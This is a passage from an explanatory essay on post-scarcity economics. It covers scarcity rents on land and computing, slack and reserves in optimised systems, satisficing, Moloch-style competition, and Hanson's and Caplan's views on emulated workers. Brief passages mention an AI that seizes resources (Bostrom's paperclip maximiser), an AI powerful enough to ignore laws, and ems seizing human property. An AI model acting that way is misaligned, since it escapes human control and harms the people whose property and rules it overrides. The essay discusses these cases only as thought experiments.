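If ρ is 1, doubling her consumption halves the satisfaction from another unit, so when the price halves, she buys twice as much and her spending doesn't change. The same borderline assumption implies that a worker keeps her hours constant however high her wage rises. If ρ is above 1, satisfaction falls faster as she consumes more, so she spends less on automated goods and the price of the fixed good rises. If ρ is below 1, she spends more on automated goods and the price of the fixed good falls.

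Song simulated a 100,000-fold improvement in technology in an economy where the highest possible price of the fixed good was 10. The price rose by 7.1 when ρ was 1.8, did not change when ρ was 1, and fell by 3.7 when ρ was 0.6. Cheap bread probably fits the first case, since people can eat only so much. The growth in spending on computing looks more like the third case, though rising incomes and new uses may explain part of it.

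### Who gets the fixed good

In this model, a doubling of land prices need not be bad for tenants. Suppose ten people live in the example economy, each with 10 units of the general resource. Five of them own two plots of land each, and the other five own none. Everyone spends the same amount on automated goods.

Before the technology improves, a tenant spends 6 on automated goods and has 4 left. Because β = γ, she spends half of what is left on land, and this 2 buys half a plot. If the price of land doubles to 8 after the improvement, she spends 2 on automated goods and has 8 left. She again spends half of what is left on land, and this 4 still buys half a plot.

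Her rent for the same half plot has doubled, but she is still better off because she now has 20 automated goods instead of 6, and twice as much of the general resource to consume.

She is much worse off if automation also makes her work less valuable. The model has no wages, but we can represent this by cutting her income from 10 to 4 and giving the difference to the other residents. She spends 2 on automated goods and 1 on land, which now pays for only an eighth of a plot. The town as a whole is as rich as in the previous case, and automated goods are just as cheap.

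Song proves a general rule for economies in which people's consumption of automated goods is already settled. Each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of her share of land ownership and her share of the purchasing power people have left after buying automated goods, not counting income from land. The weight on land ownership is β/(β + γ), which is one half in the example.

Under this rule, a reform that equalises land ownership can make access to land less equal. Suppose one person has 75 percent of the purchasing power and 25 percent of the land, and a second person has the reverse. Each uses half the land. If a reform gave them equal ownership, the first would use 62.5 percent and the second 37.5 percent. If the first person had started with 75 percent of both, the same reform would have reduced her use from 75 to 62.5 percent of the land. The effect of a reform therefore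 depends on whether the people with high incomes also own the land.

Cheap production makes basic-needs post-scarcity easier to provide. Guaranteeing *g* units of the automated good to each of *N* people takes *qNg* units of the general resource, an amount that falls towards zero as *q* does. But someone still has to provide the guarantee, and it would not cover necessities such as housing, which need land as well as machines.

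### A fixed stock of computers and a limit on their output

Computing power is harder to classify than land, because technical progress can make the same machines do more. Suppose a town has a thousand computer chips and cannot get more. Better software lets each chip answer ten times as many requests. If the residents want no more answers than before, the chips are no longer a bottleneck, and the income from owning them shrinks towards zero. In Song's simulation of an economy with 1,000 units of the general resource and a fixed stock of computing power, the rent earned by the owners of computing power falls from 64 to almost nothing.

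If something such as a licence limits the total number of answers, and residents want more than the limit allows, better software makes each answer cheaper to produce, but the price does not fall with the cost because buyers still compete for a limited number of answers. Whoever owns the right to supply the answers keeps the difference, which is called rent. When Song simulates a limit like this, the rent rises from 446 to 607.

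The two cases also differ in how much owning computing power affects people's access to other things. When the limit binds, a person who owns an extra percentage point of computing power gets about 0.3 of a percentage point more of the fixed good. With only a fixed stock and fixed demand, that person gets practically no more of it.

The rent in the first case vanishes only if demand stays where it is, and demand for computing is growing fast. Owners of computing power may therefore earn scarcity rents for as long as capacity lags behind demand. But firms can build more data centres, so computing power is less like land than the current market might suggest.

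### How far to trust the model

All these results are theoretical. Song used the simulations to check the theorems and did not calibrate them to any real economy, so the numbers are not forecasts.

The model assumes competitive pricing, which keeps the price of the automated good equal to its cost. A company with exclusive rights can charge more, as in Frase's story, and keep some of the savings from automation instead of passing them all on to its customers. This is one reason not to apply the model directly to streamed music. Another is that many people can listen to the same recording at once, whereas each unit of the model's automated good serves only one buyer.

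The model also has only one fixed good. If land were useful only together with a second bottleneck, such as a connection to the electricity grid, the economy might have several possible sets of prices instead of one. The logarithmic preferences matter too, because they make people divide their remaining money between land and the general resource in the same proportions however rich they become, which real people might not do. Real cities also respond to high land prices by building upwards and outwards, which the model rules out by keeping *S* constant.

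Song proposes several ways to test the theory. One is to look at places where total resources and the supply of land have not changed. If land rents there tend to rise when real spending on automated goods rises, the theory is wrong.

### Krueger's attack on the term

In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea of post-scarcity "bullshit", though he accepts that AI could greatly raise everyone's standard of living. He lists five things he thinks will never be abundant: physical space, health and longevity, status, security, and energy.

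Krueger's best argument is that the world is already rich enough to give everyone a decent standard of living, yet people still die of preventable causes while others buy expensive cars. He says that $5,000 is enough to save a life. He blames competition for money, power and status, along with people's need to find meaning in work, and he doubts that more technology will change either. If he is right, high productivity does not by itself produce basic-needs post-scarcity.

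His list is less convincing, because the five things on it are scarce for different reasons. Space is physically limited, and one person can rise in status only if others fall. Energy is also finite, but the sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times as much as people now use, and the main obstacle for now is the cost of capturing it. Security against a rival may require being stronger than the rival, but a person can be secure against hunger without anyone else going hungry.

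One reader objected to the inclusion of health. The reader argued that people can always find uses for more space and energy, but a person whom medicine keeps alive and well needs only steady upkeep, so the demand for health could be fully met. The growth of medical spending since Keynes's day supports Krueger, but the new medicine mostly treated people who were already ill. A technology that reliably prevented illness might reduce spending, so the reader could be right about the distant future even if Krueger is right about the next few decades.

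In another reply, a reader argued that wealth has already transformed people's lives, pointing to the enormous rise in life expectancy. The reader estimated that, in today's money, eradicating smallpox cost less than $1,000 per life saved and relief during the Russian famine of 1921–23 cost about $300. On these figures, saving a life now costs $5,000 partly because people have already used many of the cheapest ways to do it, which is a sign of success. Krueger answered that he had never denied that wealth made a difference.

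Neither reply shows that the trend will continue in an economy that no longer needs workers. Korinek attributes the rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution to the scarcity of human labour, which made workers valuable as machines and technology improved. If machines can replace that labour, most people will have to benefit from further growth in some other way, such as ownership or public provision.

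## Slack in an optimised system, and what optimisation leaves out

If machines take over most production, many people will have hours that are no longer needed for it. Those hours are a form of slack, meaning resources, time or money not committed to the objective at hand. Optimisation often removes slack in practice, but it doesn't have to, because even a perfect plan can leave resources idle. Critics of efficiency often assume that removing slack is part of optimising. The engineer Deb Chachra, for example, writes in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Against optimization* that "optimizing a system means taking out any slack".

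### A bakery with twelve spare hours

Suppose a bakery makes *x* batches of bread and *y* batches of pastries a day. A batch of bread earns 3 and a batch of pastries earns 2, in tens of dollars. Each batch needs an hour in the oven. Bread takes two sacks of flour and one hour of labour, while pastries take one sack and three hours. The bakery has 10 oven hours, 16 sacks of flour and 30 hours of labour, so its owner has to solve this problem:

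maximise 3*x* + 2*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10 (oven), 2*x* + *y* ≤ 16 (flour) and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 30 (labour), with neither *x* nor *y* below zero

This is a linear programme, because the objective and all the constraints are simple sums. The best plan is six batches of bread and four of pastries, which earns 26. Baking only bread would earn 24, and only pastries 20.

| Resource | Available | Used | Slack | Shadow price |
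|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven hours | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Sacks of flour | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Labour hours | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

The shadow price of a resource is how much one more unit would raise the best possible earnings. With an eleventh oven hour, the bakery could switch to five batches of bread and six of pastries and earn 27. A thirty-first hour of labour would add nothing, because the bakers already have twelve idle hours.

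The table illustrates a general rule called complementary slackness. *Duality in Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) states it in economic terms: a resource has a positive value only if the best plan uses all of it. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Notes VI* explain the rule with a story about a buyer who wants the firm's whole stock of resources. The buyer must offer prices at which the owner would earn at least as much by selling the ingredients of each product as by making it. The lowest acceptable offer here is 1 for each oven hour, 1 for each sack and nothing for labour, which totals 10 + 16 + 0 = 26, exactly what the best plan earns.

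This equality always holds at the best plan, and it means that an unused resource has a price of zero. The plan's earnings equal both the value of the resources it uses and the value of the whole stock, so the leftover resources are worth nothing in total. Since no price is negative, each leftover resource must have a price of zero.

A shadow price of zero applies only to small changes. If the bakery lost all 30 hours of labour, it could bake nothing. If it had exactly 18 hours, an extra hour would still add nothing to earnings, but losing an hour would cut them by 0.2.

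Optimisation doesn't guarantee workers free time. If the owner pays by the hour, she will stop paying for the twelve hours she doesn't need. If she pays a fixed wage, she will look for other work for the bakers. If they can make deliveries that earn 0.5 an hour, filling the twelve idle hours would raise earnings to 32. She can earn more by giving up pastries, which take a lot of labour. Eight batches of bread and 22 hours of deliveries earn 35. The bakers are then busy for all thirty hours, while the oven is idle for two hours a day.

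In a problem with three resources, the number of activities in the best plan plus the number of resources with slack is three, apart from ties. An owner with as many worthwhile activities as resources may therefore leave nothing idle. If something is left idle, it may be an oven rather than a person, because both count only as resources in the problem.

An idle hour is not necessarily leisure. A baker waiting behind the counter for the next customer can't go home, and one sent home without pay may spend the afternoon looking for work. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, criticises standard economic theory for treating all time outside work as leisure, whether a person is employed or unemployed, rich or poor. He calls unemployment the antithesis of leisure.

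### Why it can be efficient to keep a reserve

The bakery's owner knew exactly what she could make and sell. When demand is uncertain, there is a better argument that an optimised system will keep some slack.

A hypothetical repair desk serves customers one at a time and can handle an average of 10 an hour. Customers arrive at random, and some repairs take longer than others. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, if an average of λ customers arrive each hour, each customer spends an average of 1/(10 − λ) hours waiting and being served.

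| Load | Customers per hour | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours |

Delays grow so fast because the desk cannot save its quiet minutes for a busy period. At 99 percent load, it has so little spare time that a queue from one bad morning can last for days.

How much spare capacity is worth paying for? Let *c* be the hourly cost of being able to serve one more customer an hour, and let *h* be the cost of an hour of a customer's time. The total cost is lowest when

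capacity = λ + √(*h*λ/*c*)

The second term is the reserve, and it is above zero whenever customers' time has any value. If 8 customers arrive each hour and *h* is half of *c*, the best capacity is 10 customers an hour. The desk is then idle for a fifth of the time, and customers spend 30 minutes there on average. Removing that idle time would make the system worse by the objective being optimised.

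The optimal reserve depends on whose costs the objective includes. If the owner counts only a sixteenth of the cost of customers' time, perhaps because they have nowhere else to go, the best reserve for her falls from 2 to 0.5, and customers spend two hours at the desk instead of 30 minutes.

Resilience trades off against low costs on an ordinary day, but a planner who also counts the cost of bad days will pay for some resilience. In *Against Optimization*, the political scientist Brian Klaas contrasts two accidents to make a popular argument for resilience, that it trades off directly against optimisation. In 2021, a container ship blocked the Suez Canal, which carried 12 percent of world trade, for six days, and one analysis put the damage at $73 billion. In December 2024, a ship probably cut a power cable between Finland and Estonia, but Estonia had other sources of electricity and suffered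 no blackout. These two cases can't establish a direct trade-off, and the repair desk is a counterexample.

### Pooling and prediction shrink the reserve

Better technology could make most of this reserve unnecessary. One way is to pool demand. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review a rule for large systems such as call centres and hospitals. If the work would keep λ servers busy on average, the system needs about λ + β√λ servers, where β is higher when short waits matter more. Random fluctuations partly cancel out in a large group, so the reserve has to grow only with the square root of the load. With β = 1, the rule gives these figures:

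| Average load | Servers needed | Spare servers | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A large system has more spare servers than a small one, but they make up a much smaller share of its total. A single repair desk at 99 percent load has very long waits, while a network of ten thousand desks can run at the same load with short ones.

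Even partial pooling can shorten queues considerably. A 2012 thesis, *On the Power of Centralization in Distributed Processing*, models many stations, each with its own queue. At 99.99 percent load, separate stations would have queues of about 10,000 jobs. If a tenth of the total capacity moves to a central server that serves the longest queue, the thesis's formula gives queues of roughly 87 jobs.

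Prediction can shorten queues further. *Queuing with future information* (Spencer, Sudan and Xu, 2012) studies a server whose manager can send some jobs elsewhere, such as to a cloud computing company. If she can redirect up to a tenth of the total capacity but can't foresee future jobs, the average queue grows without limit as the load approaches 100 percent. If she knows all future arrivals and service times, it levels off at nine jobs. She can achieve the same result by seeing only a limited time ahead, provided that this window lengthens slowly as the load rises.

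Bray (2026), in *An Ω(log(N)/N) Lookahead is Sufficient to Bound Costs*, finds something similar in a system with many servers and more customers than it can serve, some paying a premium price and others a discounted one. The money lost to fluctuations grows with the number of servers unless the manager can see a short way ahead, in which case the loss stays below a fixed limit. The cushion comes from discount customers whom the system would have turned away anyway, and not from idle servers, as Bray had expected. The manager can let in a few more of these customers whenever there is a gap, so the servers have almost no rest.

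These results weaken the argument that uncertainty will always justify keeping slack, but they have limits. Pooling works when one person's emergency is unrelated to another's. If an epidemic could raise demand for hospital beds by 20 percent everywhere at once, a hospital system needs a 20 percent reserve, however large the system is. The theorems about prediction also assume that the manager's information about the future is correct. An optimiser would therefore find it hardest to justify removing reserves against rare shocks that affect everybody.

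### Reserves, organisational slack, X-inefficiency and satisficing

People use "slack" for several things that better optimisation would affect differently. One is reserve capacity, which is kept idle for a reason. The repair desk's quiet minutes, for example, aren't strictly slack, because the owner has committed them to keeping waits short. Better optimisation removes a reserve only when the reason for keeping it disappears.

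The term "organisational slack" comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of workers, managers, owners, customers and suppliers, each of whom must receive enough to stay. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond the total it needs to keep them all. It may take the form of generous wages, comfortable offices or prices below what customers would tolerate. In a bad year, the firm can cut these extras without losing anyone it needs, so slack can serve as a reserve even though nobody planned it as one. It also gives people some of the comfort that the persistence claim is about, though a rival without it may be able to undercut the firm.

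In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term X-inefficiency for a firm getting less from its resources than it could, typically because weak competition or poor management gives people little reason to try harder. If the bakery used all its flour and oven time but earned only 23 because of careless work, the missing 3 would be X-inefficiency. This is the waste that the town's engineers are looking for. But George Stigler objected in 1976 that much of this supposed waste is something people want. A baker who works at an easy pace makes less bread but has a more pleasant day, so the lost bread is waste only if bread is the sole objective.

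Satisficing means looking through options until you find one that is good enough. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term in the 1950s, argued that people do this because they rarely have the information or time to find the best option. They raise their standard if good options turn out to be easy to find, and lower it if they turn out to be hard to find. A baker who wanted to earn at least 24 might stop at the all-bread plan, leaving two oven hours and 22 labour hours unused. Cheap computing makes it easier to keep looking, so AI is especially likely to remove slack that exists only because nobody found a better plan.

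### Where the objective comes from

The baker could also choose to keep those 22 hours free. Suppose she owns the bakery, does all the work herself and values a free hour at 0.5, the same amount that a delivery would have earned. As in the delivery plan, she does best by baking eight batches of bread, worth 24, but the 22 hours are now free time, worth 11. She has ten more free hours than the original plan left idle because her objective includes leisure.

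Optimisation cannot determine what an hour of leisure is worth. In *Limits of Optimization*, Carissimo and Korecki (2023) describe choosing an objective as a value choice. One could try to optimise that choice, but doing so would require another objective, and so on without end. They also point out that an objective has to be measurable, so things like trust and friendship tend to be left out unless someone finds a number to represent them.

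It is harder to choose an objective for a whole town, because people disagree. Suppose three residents vote on how to use the gains from new machines:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Shorter week | Cheaper goods | Better hospital |
| Ben | Cheaper goods | Better hospital | Shorter week |
| Cleo | Better hospital | Shorter week | Cheaper goods |

A majority prefers a shorter working week to cheaper goods, a majority prefers cheaper goods to a better hospital, and a majority prefers a better hospital to a shorter working week. These preferences form a cycle, so the town's engineers have no consistent ranking to maximise.

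The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. Consider any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, whatever those individual rankings may be. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
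- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Collective choice is still possible despite the theorem. If the only question is how long the working week should be, and each resident likes a proposal less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting settles on the middle resident's favourite. A planner can also add up how strongly people feel, but must then decide how to compare Ada's satisfaction with Ben's. Every way around the theorem involves a judgement that a reasonable person could dispute, and "the optimal society" has no meaning until someone makes such a judgement.

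Even an objective that everyone accepts can go wrong once officials measure it. Klaas gives the example of a $416 million American programme that aimed to train 75,000 Afghan women. Officials could count workshops and hours of training, but a later evaluation found that only 55 women got jobs, and it was unclear whether even those jobs resulted from the programme.

In that case, the measure was poor from the start. A good measure can also become poor when people have a reason to improve their score, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Carissimo and Korecki use American college entrance exams as an example. Once places depend on the exam, students study the test format or cheat, and those whose parents can afford tutors gain an advantage, so the score partly measures wealth. Measures of leisure have the same problem. If a town rewarded officials for raising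 average time off work, they could meet the target by putting people out of work.

### An outcome that nobody chose

Optimisation need not threaten the baker's leisure or reserves, because she decides for herself and can make them part of her objective. That defence of optimisation does not extend to an economy, which, as Carissimo and Korecki note, contains optimisation processes without being one itself. Its overall result may not be the best by anybody's objective.

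Suppose ten firms supply each other with parts. Keeping spare stock costs a firm 3 and saves each of the ten firms 1 by stopping delays from spreading. If all ten keep it, each gains 10 and pays 3, so each is 7 better off than if none did. But a firm that gives up its own stock saves 3 and loses only 1. If every firm looks after its own profit, the whole reserve disappears, even though all ten wanted it. The firms would then suffer the kind of damage found in Oxford modelling that Klaas cites, in which small delays cascade through a network when buffers are very thin.

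The firms could prevent this by signing a contract, or a government could require a minimum stock. The reserve would then survive because an institution protects it, and this is the weakest of the three senses in which optimisation "cannot" remove something.

### The proposal to replace optimising with satisficing

Some critics want to change the goal of the economy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to growth is likely to pursue growth at people's expense. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating a higher national income as a goal. They propose satisficing instead, which they define as meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one objective to the extreme. Under this approach, a surplus of one thing cannot make up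 for a shortfall in another.

O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things like health and education, and its outer ring marks the most pressure the natural world can bear. To keep the economy between the two, they suggest caps on resource use, including the energy data centres consume. They fear that efficiency alone would fail because people would use the savings to produce more. Communities would decide together what counts as "enough".

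The proposal helps protect slack, because a society that has met its thresholds has no standing reason to put every remaining hour to work. It also protects people who fall below a threshold, because great wealth for others would not offset their hunger, as it could in an average.

But thresholds do not remove the difficult choices. Suppose the baker wants to earn at least 20 and have at least 15 free hours. Many plans meet both thresholds, and she still has to choose between them. If she wants to earn at least 25 and have at least 20 free hours, no plan will do, because the most she can earn in the remaining ten hours is 24.4. She then has to trade a little of her earnings or free time for the other, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing is more than meeting the minima, but they leave the further choice to public deliberation, which faces Arrow's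 problem again.

It may also be hard to keep the definition of "enough" fixed. In Simon's account, people raise their standards when good options are easy to find, and the needs that people consider basic have grown since Keynes's day. A community that votes on its thresholds every few years could keep raising them, and so continue to pursue growth.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that an AI tasked with getting everyone into the Doughnut is less likely to cause a disaster than one that maximises national income. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by saying that a disaster is harder to imagine. They use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips as a warning. But Bostrom also considered an AI with the goal of making only a million paperclips, and argued that it might keep consuming resources to become more certain that it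 had reached its target.

Caps on resources are the most practical part of the plan, since they limit total use however efficient machines become. They also create scarcity rents. In Song's simulation of a limit on computing output, better software increased the income of whoever owned the right to supply that output. A cap on data centres' energy could similarly raise the income of companies that hold the permits, unless the government auctioned the permits or taxed the gains and shared the money.

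## Would competition consume every surplus?

The ten firms that gave up their spare stock all wanted the reserve they lost. Some opponents of the persistence claim think competition eventually does the same to every surplus. Their argument has four steps:

1. Competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, such as rest, safety or art.
2. Those who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse.
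3. Technology keeps removing the obstacles to further sacrifices.
4. Eventually nobody has anything left to spend on anything except competing.

The best-known version of this argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch was an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. Alexander uses the name as a metaphor for incentives that make everyone worse off but that nobody can escape alone.

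In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food. At first they have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short, and then one sect gives up art to spend more time foraging. Fewer of its members starve, so it grows at the expense of the others. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

Alexander thinks four restraints have kept human societies from ending up like the island, and that technology could weaken all of them:

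| Restraint | Example | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | Animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor have more than they can eat for a while | Workers that owners can copy quickly use up the excess |
| Physical limits | Starved and exhausted slaves produce little, so extreme cruelty doesn't pay | Machines need no food or sleep |
| Competition that serves people | A coffee plantation has to please its customers and keep its pickers | A robot replaces the pickers |
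| Coordination | Laws and social norms punish people who cheat | An AI stronger than everyone else combined could ignore the rules |

Alexander sees coordination as the only possible long-term solution. He hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. But leisure and enjoyment would then depend entirely on that AI's objective.

### Hanson's "dream time"

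In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that today's spare resources are temporary. People have been getting richer only because income has grown faster than population. If income doubled once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, which he thinks is impossible in a galaxy of 10⁷⁰ atoms. For now, people are rich enough to live long and happily even while acting on false beliefs and having few children. Hanson calls this period the dream time and expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence.

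The arithmetic shows that growth has to end, but a society could stop growing while it was still rich. Incomes would fall back to subsistence only if population kept growing faster than output. People in rich countries have fewer children, but Hanson points out that some groups in those countries, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster. He expects such groups to outgrow the economy eventually, unless "strong central controls" prevent it.

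This forecast requires children to inherit their parents' wish for a large family. Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, whose members believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. If 2 percent of a population has eight children per couple while everyone else has two, that group will make up more than half the population after three generations. But Quiverfull's supporters admit that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If only a fifth of a couple's eight children stay, the couple leaves 1.6 successors, too few to replace the two parents.

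Other people may also restrict a group's growth. One reader of Hanson's essay replied that whoever is in charge would limit reproduction wherever it began to cause problems. Hanson later wrote in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024) that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful it might be to return to behaviour better suited to survival.

Machine workers could make his forecast much more plausible. A copy of a program starts with the same skills and goals as the original, so there is no equivalent of a child leaving the church. Copying it could also take minutes, while raising a child takes decades.

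### How copying could bring income down to subsistence

The English economist Thomas Malthus described the mechanism behind Hanson's forecast in 1798. When income rises above subsistence, more children survive. More workers then share the same land, so each produces less, and income falls until the population stops growing. DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, says Malthusian pressures kept almost every population below $1.50 per person per day, in today's money, between 7000 BC and AD 1500. The average person is now about twenty times richer.

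Suppose the automated town's output grows by 7 percent a year, while the number of machine workers doubles every year. Income per worker then changes each year by a factor of 1.07 ÷ 2 = 0.535, so it nearly halves. If each worker starts by earning 100 times its running cost, meaning the cost of its electricity and hardware, it will earn only its running cost after *t* years, where

100 × 0.535ᵗ = 1, which gives *t* = log 100 ÷ log(1/0.535) ≈ 7.4

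The result is completely different if the workers are people and their number grows by 1 percent a year:

| Year | Output | Income per worker, if numbers double yearly | Income per worker, if numbers grow 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 114 | 28.6 | 112 |
| 4 | 131 | 8.2 | 126 |
| 6 | 150 | 2.3 | 141 |
| 8 | 172 | 0.7 | 159 |

In practice, machine income would not stay below 1 for long, because owners would lose money on each new copy and would slow their copying until it matched the growth of output. A higher starting income would not help much. Workers who began by earning 10,000 times their running cost would be earning only that cost in less than fifteen years.

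This example exaggerates the danger, because output grows by 7 percent however many workers there are. Extra workers normally produce something. To allow for this, let *f* measure how much production depends on things nobody can expand, such as land. Under a standard assumption about production, doubling both the workers and their equipment multiplies output by 2¹⁻ᶠ. If better technology adds 7 percent a year, output per worker changes each year by a factor of

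1.07 × 2¹⁻ᶠ ÷ 2 = 1.07 × 2⁻ᶠ

If workers' share of output stays the same, their income changes at the same rate:

| Dependence on fixed resources (*f*) | Years to fall from 100 times running cost to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (extra workers add nothing) | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 65 |
| 0.1 | about 2,800 |
| 0.05 | never, because income rises |

Fast copying would therefore make machine workers poor only if fixed resources also matter and technology improves too slowly to make up for the crowding. Hanson's point about the size of the galaxy is relevant here, because technology cannot improve for ever. If it stopped improving, income would fall from 100 times running cost to running cost itself in about 66 years, even with *f* at only 0.1.

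### Hanson and Caplan on who would be poor

Humans could live well even if machine workers were poor. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in *What the Future Holds* (2011) that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely on this. In Caplan's account, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, because machines are cheap and almost perfect substitutes for human workers. But humans also own land, capital and vast numbers of machines, so they can live well without wages. Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that people could keep getting richer as their numbers grew.

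Their remaining disagreement was mostly about who counts. Hanson is thinking of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, which he considers our descendants. If ems have experiences as we do, most people in this future are poor. Caplan remarks that if machines have no mental states, they no more consume wages than his toaster eats bread.

Hanson also denies that poor ems would have to be miserable. Caplan's 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's argument that ems would work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and could enjoy excellent entertainment in their time off. Caplan asks why their owners would not threaten them with pain to make them work harder. Hanson thinks employers' reluctance to use pain today suggests that it is not very useful in advanced jobs. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if employers hurt them,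 and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, were strongly motivated by fear. Caplan's argument is stronger, because it would be unwise to rely on cruelty being unprofitable. An em's enjoyment would be much safer if it had the right to leave.

Humans would depend on the ems to respect their property. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers don't rob, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Caplan replies that ems would think fast enough to experience millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure within that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent.

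That calculation assumes that the risk never falls, however long the ems have lived under the same laws. Caplan doesn't expect a seizure, because he thinks people would choose to copy the most docile workers. But his figures show that property rights that seem secure by human standards may have to last through what is, for the ems, a very long history.

### Wages too low for people to live on

The subsistence wage can be very different for a machine and a person. One reader of Caplan's 2011 post on Econlib pointed out that wages would fall to the machines' subsistence level, which would probably be below the human one. Hanson has made the same point, warning that "Wages could fall so far that most humans could not live on them" (quoted in the blog post *Are Machines Replacing Humans?*).

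Suppose a machine can do an hour of ordinary work for 50 cents, and a worker needs $20 a day for food and housing. No employer who could use the machine would pay her more than 50 cents an hour, so she would earn at most $5 in a ten-hour day. In Malthus's model, wages would eventually recover because the population would shrink and labour would become scarce. Here, owners could replace the missing people with more machines, so human wages might never recover.

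According to the principle of comparative advantage, someone who is worse than others at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in what she is least bad at. The resident may therefore always find something to sell, but the principle does not guarantee that she can sell it for $20 a day.

Hanson compares human jobs to land and improving machines to rising water. While the water covers only the shore, machines make the remaining workers more productive and wages rise. But if much of the land is flat, a further rise could flood most of it at once. Work that customers want from a particular human would be on higher ground. This is not a forecast for the next few years, since labour's share of income is still 45 percent in even the most extreme 2030 scenario described earlier.

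If wages did fall this far, people would have to live on income from property, help from others or public payments. The resident's $20 a day comes to $7,300 a year. If her savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation, she needs

$7,300 ÷ 0.05 = $146,000

But her cost of living may rise faster than other prices. Another Econlib reader warned that land rents would become enormous in Caplan's scenario, and people need somewhere to live even if food is cheap. If her cost of living rises by 3 percent a year after inflation, she needs

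$7,300 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $365,000

If it rises as fast as her savings earn interest, no sum will support her forever. Owning her home would protect her from much of this risk. Most adults worldwide own far less than $146,000, so Caplan's comfortable future requires either a much wider distribution of property or public payments, which depend on politics.

A resident with nothing but subsistence wages would also lose her affordability margin, because a day's necessities would cost all the money she had. If she had to work every possible hour to earn those wages, she would have no leisure either.

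### Imperfect competition and limited altruism

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most of Alexander's examples are much less bad in real life. Most people in Malthusian conditions have still had lives outside work. Employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and most countries keep military spending to a reasonable share of their income. Mowshowitz thinks people despair because they imagine every competition is perfect.

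His sequel, *Perfect Competition*, lists the conditions for that, including identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs. Real markets rarely come close to meeting them, so competitors usually have some room to pursue other aims. This is good evidence about the past, but it doesn't answer the claim that technology will remove the remaining restraints. Mowshowitz concedes this in the case of a very powerful AI.

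He also concedes, unnecessarily, that if every market were perfectly competitive, wages would fall to bare subsistence. But suppose a hundred identical farms compete for fifty workers, each of whom would add $200 a day to a farm's revenue. A farm that offers less than $200 will lose its workers to a rival that offers more, so competition turns the farms' profits into wages. Wages fall to subsistence only if the number of workers keeps growing until they are no longer scarce.

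Perfect competition can also benefit shoppers. When a rival bakery forces a baker to lower her bread prices, her lost profit becomes a larger margin for her customers, so the surplus still exists. Customers benefit only if they can afford the lower price, so the threat to affordability margins comes mainly from lost income.

Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that extreme competition could last. People with nothing to spare neglect their children's upbringing, their infrastructure and their social norms, and then an unexpected threat destroys their society. This may limit how bad things get, though people would still suffer in the collapse. He accepts that shocks may become rarer in a technologically advanced world. Better prediction, which lets a system run with smaller reserves, could also make them rarer.

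Alexander's argument also depends on how selfish competitors are. In another of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops it costs $300 a month. Each farm earns nothing if none of them has a filter and $700 if they all do, but a farmer who removes her filter saves $300 and loses only $1.

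A little altruism would not be enough to make a farmer install a filter. Suppose each farmer values a dollar for someone else at 5 cents of her own. Her filter saves her $1 and the other farms $999, which is worth about $50 to her, far less than the filter's $300 cost. She would install it voluntarily only if she valued other people's dollars at about 30 cents each.

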